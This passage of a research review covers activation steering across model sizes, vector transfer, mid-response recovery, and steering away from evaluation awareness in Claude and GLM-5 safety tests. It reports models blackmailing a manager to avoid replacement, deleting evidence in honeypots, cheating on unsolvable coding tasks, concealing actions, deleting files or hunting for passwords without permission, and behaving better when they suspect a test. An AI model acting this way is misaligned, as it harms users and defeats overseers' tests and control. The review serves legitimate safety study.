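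Steering still worked in the five largest models that Wu, Zhao and Chen tested, which had 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average effect was 4.5 in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 11.0 in the 8-billion-parameter version. In Gemma 2, it was 22.9 at 27 billion parameters and 21.0 at 9 billion. The researchers tried fewer layers and strengths in the large models and may have missed the best settings, so the lower figure for the larger Llama model may not reflect a real decline. They conclude only that steering does not vanish at these sizes.

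### Moving a vector from a small model to a larger one

If models of different sizes represent concepts in related ways, researchers could find a vector in a cheap model and use it in an expensive one. The vector needs converting first, because an activation has 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, trained an affine map to do this. Such a map multiplies the activation by a matrix A and adds a constant vector p:

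activation in the larger model ≈ A × (activation in the smaller model) + p

They ran both models on the same 10 million tokens of text and adjusted A and p to bring the predicted activations as close as possible to the real ones. They used layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller one and just under halfway through the larger.

Suppose A turns (a, b) into (2a, b, a + b), and p is (1, 0, 0). If the small model's average activation is (3, 1) with a behaviour and (1, 1) without it, its steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Applying A and then adding p turns the two averages into (7, 1, 4) and (3, 1, 2). These differ by (4, 0, 2), which is what A alone gives for the steering vector, because p cancels out. But Bello and colleagues also added p when they converted a steering vector, which would give (5, 0, 2) here and adds the same offset to every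 converted vector.

They measured success by steering the 9-billion-parameter model once with its own CAA vector and once with the converted one. For 13 of the multiple-choice datasets that Tan and colleagues had used, they compared how strongly the model preferred the intended answer to each question under the two vectors. The average correlations between these preferences ranged from 0.73 for myopic reward to 0.98 for the belief that humans are not watching.

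These correlations make the transfer look better than the evidence supports. A model prefers some answers to others before any steering, and this preference is part of both scores, so they would correlate perfectly even if neither vector did anything. The squared differences between the scores were also small, and a judge model gave similar ratings to free-form answers under both vectors, but that test used only 15 answers per strength.

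Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured a change in behaviour directly and used a much larger gap in model size. Qwen3-1.7B writes out its reasoning before answering and often rechecks work it has already done. Vitenko built a steering vector from this model to reduce the rechecking. Vitenko first trained one helper model to describe an activation in words and another to turn a description back into an activation. At 35 points in a single solution where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt, Vitenko changed the description to one in which the solution simply continued. The steering vector was the average difference between the activations rebuilt from the new and old descriptions.

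Vitenko converted this vector with affine maps and added it at paragraph breaks in three larger Qwen3 models. The largest has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. The table gives the strength as a multiple of the activation's length. The reductions in text length and the first set of accuracy changes come from 400 questions in the MATH dataset, and the last row comes from 128 harder competition problems.

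| | 1.7B | 8B | 30B | 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Reduction in text | 30.2% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| Accuracy change, MATH (points) | −2.1 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Accuracy change, competition problems (points) | −7.0 | −3.2 | −5.4 | −5.6 |

Random vectors converted by the same maps made the answers longer, so the maps alone did not cause the shortening. Difference-of-means vectors computed inside the larger models shortened the answers by 26.7% at 8 billion parameters and 25.9% at 30 billion, less than the converted vector did.

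Vitenko chose the strength for each larger model partly by matching the small model's savings on separate practice questions, so the savings were likely to be similar even if some models were harder to steer than others. The strength needed fell and then rose with model size. The largest model's setting also left little margin, since at a strength of 2 the model ran on to the length limit in 39% of its attempts.

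Steering also lowered every model's accuracy on the competition problems. The 8-billion-parameter model lost less than the smallest one, but the results for the two largest are too uncertain to show whether they also lost less. On the MATH questions, the three larger models answered about 98% or more correctly without steering, and steering did little harm.

Using the small model to read the larger ones worked less well than using it to steer them. Vitenko used the small model's helpers to describe converted activations from the 8- and 30-billion-parameter models. The descriptions mostly reflected the text the models were processing and contained little about what the larger model in particular would do next.

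Both transfer studies stayed within one family, whose models share a tokeniser and probably much of their training data. The shared tokeniser matters because the map is trained on pairs of activations for the same token, and models that divide text differently don't provide such pairs. Bello and colleagues also leave open how large a size gap the method can bridge, such as whether a model with 100 million parameters could steer one with 70 billion. Vitenko has since bridged a roughly 140-fold gap in total parameters, though for only one behaviour.

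### Recovery in mid-response

A large model may also correct itself partway through a steered answer, which averages over single answers can't show. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes started an off-topic answer, wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question while the steering vector was still active.

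Researchers gave five chat-tuned models 38 everyday questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered each answer with an SAE feature unrelated to the question. They set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model scored each attempt in a response, counting a new attempt only where the steered model explicitly started again.

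In one case, the question was how to calculate a probability and the feature was for body positions. The model began to explain standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability instead. The judge gave the first attempt 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered responses and improved its answer in 3.8%. The recovery rate was below 1% in Llama 3.1 8B and in the 2B, 9B and 27B Gemma 2 models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 unsteered responses. Steering Llama 3.3 70B with vectors made from random Wikipedia articles gave a recovery rate of 3.6%, so the behaviour does not depend on SAE features.

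A model might restart its answer because it detects the edit to its activations, or only because its text has gone off topic. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the opening of steered, off-topic answers and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Off-topic text is therefore enough to cause a restart, even if models can sometimes report a concept that researchers have injected. In comparable runs where steering continued, restarts were rarer, at 2% to 3% of cases, and improved the answer only about half the time.

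The researchers also asked why the model stayed on topic after restarting. Recent on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely, which could be the whole explanation. They tested this on 447 recoveries by scoring text written under steering in three conditions:

| Text before the scored passage | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| On-topic text written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own restart | 54.5 |

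The on-topic text, which was as long as the model's natural answer after a restart, accounted for roughly half of the improvement over having no such text. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the wording of the correction may help more than ordinary on-topic text, or that self-correction may activate other processes in the model. Selection could also explain part of the gap, because the natural answers came only from cases already counted as recoveries, while the other two conditions were not filtered this way.

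To look for features involved in recovery, researchers compared answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one, and found 26 SAE features whose activity differed. Switching these off reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%. Switching off random features with similar activity reduced neither rate.

This makes the 26 features a plausible part of the cause, but they are not a clear set of off-topic detectors. About half were no more active on mismatched answers than on matching ones, and some were less active. On 20 new questions, the recovery rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8% with the features off. With about 240 responses in each condition, that is a drop from 12 recoveries to 9, which could easily be chance.

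A prompt had a much larger effect than the features. When McKenzie and colleagues told the 70-billion-parameter model to watch for going off topic and correct itself, its restart rate rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The smaller models responded less. The prompt led to more restarts, but the share that improved the answer stayed about the same. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also increased restarts without raising their success rate.

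The study can't show that size causes recovery. Its largest model differs from the others in architecture or training as well as in scale, and McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate these explanations. Gemma 2 27B is about three times as large as Llama 3.1 8B, but it also recovered in less than 1% of cases. The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B earlier, at 41% of the way through its layers, after finding that this produced clearer recoveries. They steered the other models at 48% to 62%. An earlier edit leaves more layers in which the model can correct for it. The judge counted only explicit restarts, so a smaller model that drifted back to the question without comment would score zero.

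Recovery cannot explain the weaker steering in Llama 2 either, because a model that answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter cannot start again. Recovery would matter more for long answers, and it could weaken steering meant to make a model safer as well as steering meant to distract it.

### What a clean test of size would hold fixed

A clean test would use models that differ only in size, with the same data, tokeniser, architecture and stage of training. The Pythia models come close, since EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order, but they are old and the largest has only 12 billion parameters. Even models trained this way can differ by chance, so the test would need several training runs at each size. Wu, Zhao and Chen note that their trend across the Qwen3 models can't isolate the effect of parameter count, because the models are separate training runs.

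The test should cover many behaviours, but only those that every model can produce when asked. Otherwise, a model could seem hard to steer only because it doesn't know how to produce the behaviour. Each vector should also come from the same number of examples, because Bas and Novak found that, for one persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher strengths.

To compare models fairly, researchers would need to set the steering strength relative to the activation's length and try the same range of strengths and relative depths in every model. They would choose the best setting on one group of prompts and report results on another. Vectors of equal relative length can still affect later layers differently, so the fairest comparison may be how much of the behaviour each model shows at the same loss of fluency and relevance. Repeating the test with other vectors of the same length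 would show how much of the change any edit of that size would cause.

Measuring differences in log probability would avoid most of the problem with models that start near 0% or 100%, and reading full answers would reveal recovery and damaged text. The test would also need to be larger than existing ones. Wu, Zhao and Chen estimate that ruling out an increase of 0.3 per doubling would take three to four times as many concepts or models as they used.

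## What has happened when the largest models were steered?

Companies that build the largest models have steered them mainly to check their own safety tests. Many of these tests put a model in an invented situation where it could cheat, lie or do harm, and count how often it does. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave better than it would in real use. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness", whether or not the model mentions it. If this awareness improves a model's behaviour, using steering to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested should make the behaviour worse.

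Models represent the difference between tests and real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* used linear probes to separate test prompts from real-use prompts in Llama 3.3 70B, and the probes also classified current safety tests as tests. A probe can't show whether the model acts on this distinction. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered models towards and away from test awareness, and found that the effect on safety behaviour differed between models.

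### A model with a known answer

Suppressing evaluation awareness is hard to check in an ordinary model, because nobody knows how it would behave if it took the situation for real. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, therefore built a model whose behaviour outside tests they knew. They started from a 49-billion-parameter model in Nvidia's Nemotron family and trained it in two stages:

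1. They trained it on documents about a model that writes type hints in tests but not in real use, and that treats one particular cue as a sure sign of a test. (Type hints are notes in Python code that state what kind of data a variable holds.)
2. They trained it further to write type hints in test settings.

The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in apparent real use. When the researchers steered it towards real use and away from testing, it behaved as if it were in real use even when the cue for testing was present.

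The researchers had computed the steering vector from the original model, before either stage of training. An auditor may similarly have an earlier version of a model but no examples of the current version's hidden behaviour. The result is only a first check, because type hints are harmless and the researchers had deliberately trained the difference into the model. A habit that arises by itself could be harder to suppress.

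### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in 2025, though it doesn't publish the sizes of its models. During later training, several SAE features that seemed related to artificial situations had become more active on safety tests. The researchers chose ten SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". They also made four more vectors, each from a single pair of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" minus "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one vector at a time at every token.

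The main test was a set of honeypots, situations in which the model could benefit from misbehaving, for example by deleting evidence against it. If the model misbehaves, its action counts as misaligned.

| Test | Unsteered: mentions a test | Unsteered: misaligned | Steered: misaligned | Older Claude Sonnet 4: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
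| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

All the vectors made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to no more than 5%. Ten random SAE features of the same length reduced the mentions less and caused no misaligned actions, so adding a vector of that length was not enough by itself to produce the same effects. This comparison doesn't fully cover the four prompt-pair vectors, because the researchers didn't rescale them to that length.

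In one honeypot, the model plays a company assistant that has been passing the company's techniques to students. A maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. The unsteered model refused. When the vector for "testing" as opposed to "conversation" was subtracted, the model did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

The unsteered model never mentioned a test when it refused, so unspoken recognition that it was being tested may have contributed to the refusal. Alternatively, the edit may just have damaged the model's reasoning. The steered model deleted the files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, which Anthropic calls unusual.

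The vectors could also mix test awareness with something else, such as concern for ethics, in which case subtracting them would reduce both. Anthropic could not rule this out but thought it less likely, because neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the chosen features are about good or bad behaviour.

The researchers also checked whether the model uses these features without steering. They took 1,000 honeypot responses from an earlier training snapshot, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features weakly predicted which ones were misaligned, so the features explain a small part of the normal variation in behaviour. The earlier snapshot was also more sensitive to steering, and some vectors made it misbehave more often than Claude Sonnet 4 did. Anthropic took this as a sign that later training had improved the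 model's behaviour in ways that don't depend on recognising tests.

Evaluation awareness can change a model's behavior without any plan to deceive. Anthropic points out that noticing a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, the steered model mostly became more likely to comply with harmful instructions, and it didn't start pursuing harmful aims of its own.

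### Later Claude models

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped training on prompts that resembled these honeypots. Suppressing test awareness in that model made it mention tests less often but hardly changed its behaviour.

In 2026, Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 with a more standard procedure. It computed four vectors from contrasting prompts, including one averaged over the prompts Hua and colleagues had used, and subtracted them at every layer. Near the middle of the model, each subtracted vector was about a tenth as long as a typical activation. Stronger steering began to produce broken text. For comparison, Anthropic also steered with vectors from unrelated sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station".

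In the automated audits, only the vector contrasting testing with conversation had more than a small effect. It moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The steered model misbehaved more than the unsteered Opus 4.5, but less than Sonnet 4.5. In tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector. Steering didn't change scores on biology questions either, so the researchers found no sign that the model had been hiding its knowledge.

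Anthropic gives two possible explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. The model may be easier to misuse in real conditions than its tests suggest. Alternatively, recognizing possible tests may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests. The same process would then help it detect a real criminal's request, and steering would remove a protection that is present in real use.

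Steering also didn't remove all awareness of being tested. Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness using an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In the blackmail test, steering nearly eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly common. The measured rate may be too high, because a response counted as aware if the oracle's description of any one of 50 tokens suggested a test. If 2% of the descriptions wrongly suggested a test, independently of one another, about 64% of responses with no awareness would still count as aware.

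The evaluation group METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply.

In an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, all three test-related vectors that Anthropic tried moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest change was again in cooperation with misuse. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. In Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, suppressing test awareness increased deception more than it had in earlier models.

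In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models do, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested, some of which it did not put into words.

### Unrelated vectors in GLM-5

A team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's procedure on GLM-5, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. The only detailed account found is Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. The team used a blackmail scenario, steered at every layer, and checked that the model could still do mathematics and use software tools.

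Some unrelated vectors changed the blackmail rate as much as the vectors meant to suppress test awareness. One came from a sentence about placing a book on the top shelf, and another from a sentence about placing it on the bottom shelf. The model usually resorted to blackmail when steered towards the bottom shelf, but when steered towards the top shelf it never did and often said that it was in a test.

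A vector from one pair of sentences can easily have effects of this kind, because incidental differences in wording aren't averaged out. The vector between two nearly identical sentences may also be short, so rescaling it to a standard length amplifies those differences. Adding it at every layer lets its effects accumulate in the residual stream. Shih and colleagues found a similar result in Qwen2.5-7B, where a vector for the wrong task worked about as well as one for the right task.

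The GLM-5 result doesn't overturn Anthropic's findings. In Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the unrelated vectors had smaller effects than the vectors that worked, and a comparison in one model doesn't show what happens in another. But a few comparison vectors may not be enough to reveal that some unrelated vectors have large effects. Suppose one unrelated vector in five has an effect as large as the intended one. The chance that none of four randomly chosen comparison vectors has such an effect is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With ten it is 11%, and with twenty about 1%. The Sonnet 4.5 test used ten comparison vectors, but these were single SAE features, which might disturb a model less than differences between whole sentences.

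The GLM-5 result also makes it less reassuring when steering barely changes how often a model misbehaves. According to Smith, a vector could make the model mention tests less often and also make it less likely to misbehave when it doesn't mention one. For example, a model might mention a test in 80% of its answers and never misbehave in those, but misbehave in half of the others, for an overall rate of 10%. If steering cuts the mentions to 20% of answers but also lowers misbehaviour in the rest to 15%, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 15%, or 12%. The rate hardly changes, even though awareness of the test was preventing much of the misbehaviour.

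The team still thought that Anthropic's experiments probably revealed real changes in behaviour under test, but advised caution about safety claims that rest on steering. It also tried vectors that changed what the model treated as the test's purpose, such as measuring safety or ability. In preliminary results, these worked at least as well as vectors meant to keep the model from recognising that it was being tested.

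A model's behaviour may depend a good deal on what kind of test it thinks it is taking. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* computed a vector from 270 pairs of prompts that contrasted grading by a program with evaluation by a person. Steering towards the program made behaviour worse. A reader who separated the two halves of the contrast concluded in the comments that most of the harm came from moving towards the idea of an automated grader, and less from moving away from the idea of a human one. A model might therefore behave better when it recognises a safety test and worse when it expects a program to score its work, and a single "test awareness" vector could mix the two.

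As an alternative to steering, UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working conditions, so that models have less reason to suspect a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that open models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. In these models, removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness.

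### Emotion vectors

Steering has also changed large models' behaviour through concepts unrelated to testing. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. The researchers computed a vector for each emotion from the model's activations as it processed these stories.

Researchers steered an early, unreleased snapshot of a large model in a scenario where it learns that a manager is about to replace it and is having an affair. Without steering, the snapshot used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector increased that rate, and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. A moderate amount of "anger" also increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the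 secret as leverage.

The same two vectors affected cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Subtracting "calm" led to more cheating and to outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." Adding "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the written reasoning could stay composed, so someone who read only the text could have missed the change.

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail experiment on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model. The model chose blackmail in 86% of runs without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. The order matches Anthropic's, but the differences are small. With 100 runs per condition, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 82% and 91% about 6% of the time.

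Steering towards calm made some behaviour less safe. Anthropic took records of an earlier version of Mythos Preview doing something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. The researchers cut each record off just before the destructive step and let the model continue. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive steps more likely, while adding vectors for "frustration", "paranoia" or careful traits such as "perfectionist" made them less likely.

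Anthropic's explanation is that pleasant emotions push the model to act at once, while unpleasant ones push it to reason first. Steering with pleasant emotions did reduce how often the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. In unsteered records, the pleasant-emotion vectors were also more active before destructive steps than before harmless ones, which makes it more likely that the vectors are related to how the model normally chooses.

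In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) argues that these vectors may not represent emotions at all. The model may instead represent its situation, such as having few options left or a clear path to a goal. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from emotional stories would partly match the model's representation of the situation and could steer the model by changing that representation.

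This would explain why "paranoia", an emotion, and "perfectionist", a character trait, have the same effect, since both suggest a situation that calls for care. It would also explain why the "desperate" vector becomes less active once the model finds a way to cheat, since the model's situation has changed and it now has a way forward.

Peiris proposes a test using episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed what it had done. Anthropic studied these episodes with SAE features such as "strategic manipulation" but did not report emotion vectors for them. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are active, then something other than emotion matters for safety, and a monitor that tracks only desperation would miss it. If the two rise together, the emotional explanation becomes more plausible.

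The situational account is plausible but also hard to test. Peiris objects that the emotional account can explain any result by naming a different emotion, but the situational account could name a different situation just as easily. The model's calm tone while cheating under the "desperate" vector is weak evidence too, since people can also act out of desperation without showing it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) raises a separate doubt about the comparison with people, which is that the vectors change what the model writes but don't reorganise its attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. These doubts affect what someone should expect from the vectors in a new situation, but not the finding that they can change behaviour.

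### When turning a feature up suppresses the behaviour

In another record, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords and keys that it had no permission to use. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Anthropic stopped the search by turning this feature down, as one would expect from the label. But turning the feature up also made the search much less common, at strengths well below those that garble the model's text.

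With the feature turned down, the model didn't consider searching the memory and went about the task by ordinary means. It often called the task unsafe and refused to continue when the feature was turned up.

Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is wrong, so strengthening it slightly can make the action more likely, as happened in some other settings, while strengthening it more triggers a refusal. An auditor who tested only one strength might conclude that the feature makes the model safer or less safe, depending on the strength chosen. The effects of individual features also often changed during training.

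### The Jacobian lens

The tests above used hand-picked vectors, so researchers had to guess which prompts or labels capture a concept. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, instead computes a vector for every token in the vocabulary. Each vector measures how strongly an activation disposes the model to output that token, now or later.

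Unlike the logit lens, which treats an activation as if the later layers would leave it unchanged, the Jacobian lens first estimates what those layers do to it. For each layer, it computes

J = average of (change in a final activation ÷ small change in this activation)

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every token in them, and the final activations of that token and all later ones. Since both activations are lists of numbers, J is a matrix with an entry for each pair. The lens then scores the vocabulary with

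scores = W × norm(J × h)

where h is the activation, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and W holds the stored vector for each token.

Suppose an activation is (2, 0), and the stored vectors are (1, 0) for "no" and (0, 1) for "yes". Ignoring the rescaling, the logit lens gives "no" a score of 2 and "yes" a score of 0. If the later layers usually move the first number into the second position, J turns (2, 0) into (0, 2), and the Jacobian lens gives "no" a score of 0 and "yes" a score of 2. Averaging over many prompts separates what the activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one particular text.

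The lens also allows precise edits. The researchers take the vectors for two words, measure the activation's level along each, and swap the two levels. If the levels for "cat" and "dog" are 4 and 1, and the two vectors are perpendicular, the swap makes them 1 and 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. If the model then reasons as though the text were about a dog, it must have been using those levels. Because the swap uses levels already present in the activation, it avoids the oversized pushes that make other steering results hard to interpret.

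Only a few of these word vectors are strongly active at once. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suppressing this part of the activation leaves a model able to write fluently and understand its input, but makes complex internal reasoning much harder. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in this part of the activation although the model never wrote them. Removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour the model had not shown before. The GLM-5 result is a reason to compare such removals with equally large removals of unrelated words.

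The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the representations of those words largely undid the improvement. Because the researchers knew what training had added, the effect of the removal is easier to interpret than it would be in a model with an unknown history.

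The lens gives vectors only for concepts that fit in one token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Researchers outside Anthropic can apply it to open models, for which Neuronpedia publishes readings. Shone and Dunlap have used it to choose neurons for steering.

### Can a model notice the edit?

A model that notices an edit to its activations has a new reason to think it is being tested. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models notice such edits. Lindsey computed a vector for a concept, added it to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought, and counted a success only if the model reported the injection and named the concept.

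Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models tested, succeeded about 20% of the time at the most favourable layer and strength. It almost never reported an injection when there was none. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and strong ones could make the answer incoherent.

A model can have information about an edit even when it doesn't report one. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied that a concept had been injected, even though its internal activations showed clear signs of detecting one. When the prompt explained how a model might detect such edits, the rate at which the model reported them rose from 0.3% to about 40%, with few extra false alarms.

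In these experiments, researchers asked the model directly about injections, which safety tests don't do, so the results don't show that Claude noticed the edits in Anthropic's audits. But they are a reason for auditors to check whether it did, perhaps by reading the activations for signs of detection as well as of test awareness. The recoveries in Llama 3.3 70B don't require the model to detect an edit, since off-topic text alone was enough to trigger them.

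### Steering for users

Steering has had little use in the largest commercial models outside research. Golden Gate Claude was a brief demonstration. Google DeepMind tried a more practical use, training vectors to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful, which Turner and Kurzeja described in January 2025. Ordinary prompts worked much better on the next version of Gemini 1.5, and the project ended because the vectors didn't beat them. The models and the benchmark are now old, but steering also failed to beat prompting in most comparisons on small models.

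In 2026, Anthropic planned to steer a product as a safeguard. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an essay by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the system card announced this for a narrow set of cases. If a user seemed to want help developing frontier AI models, Anthropic would alter the request or steer the model to make it less helpful, without telling the user. After a strongly negative reaction, Anthropic changed the policy within 48 hours and sent flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 with a visible notice.
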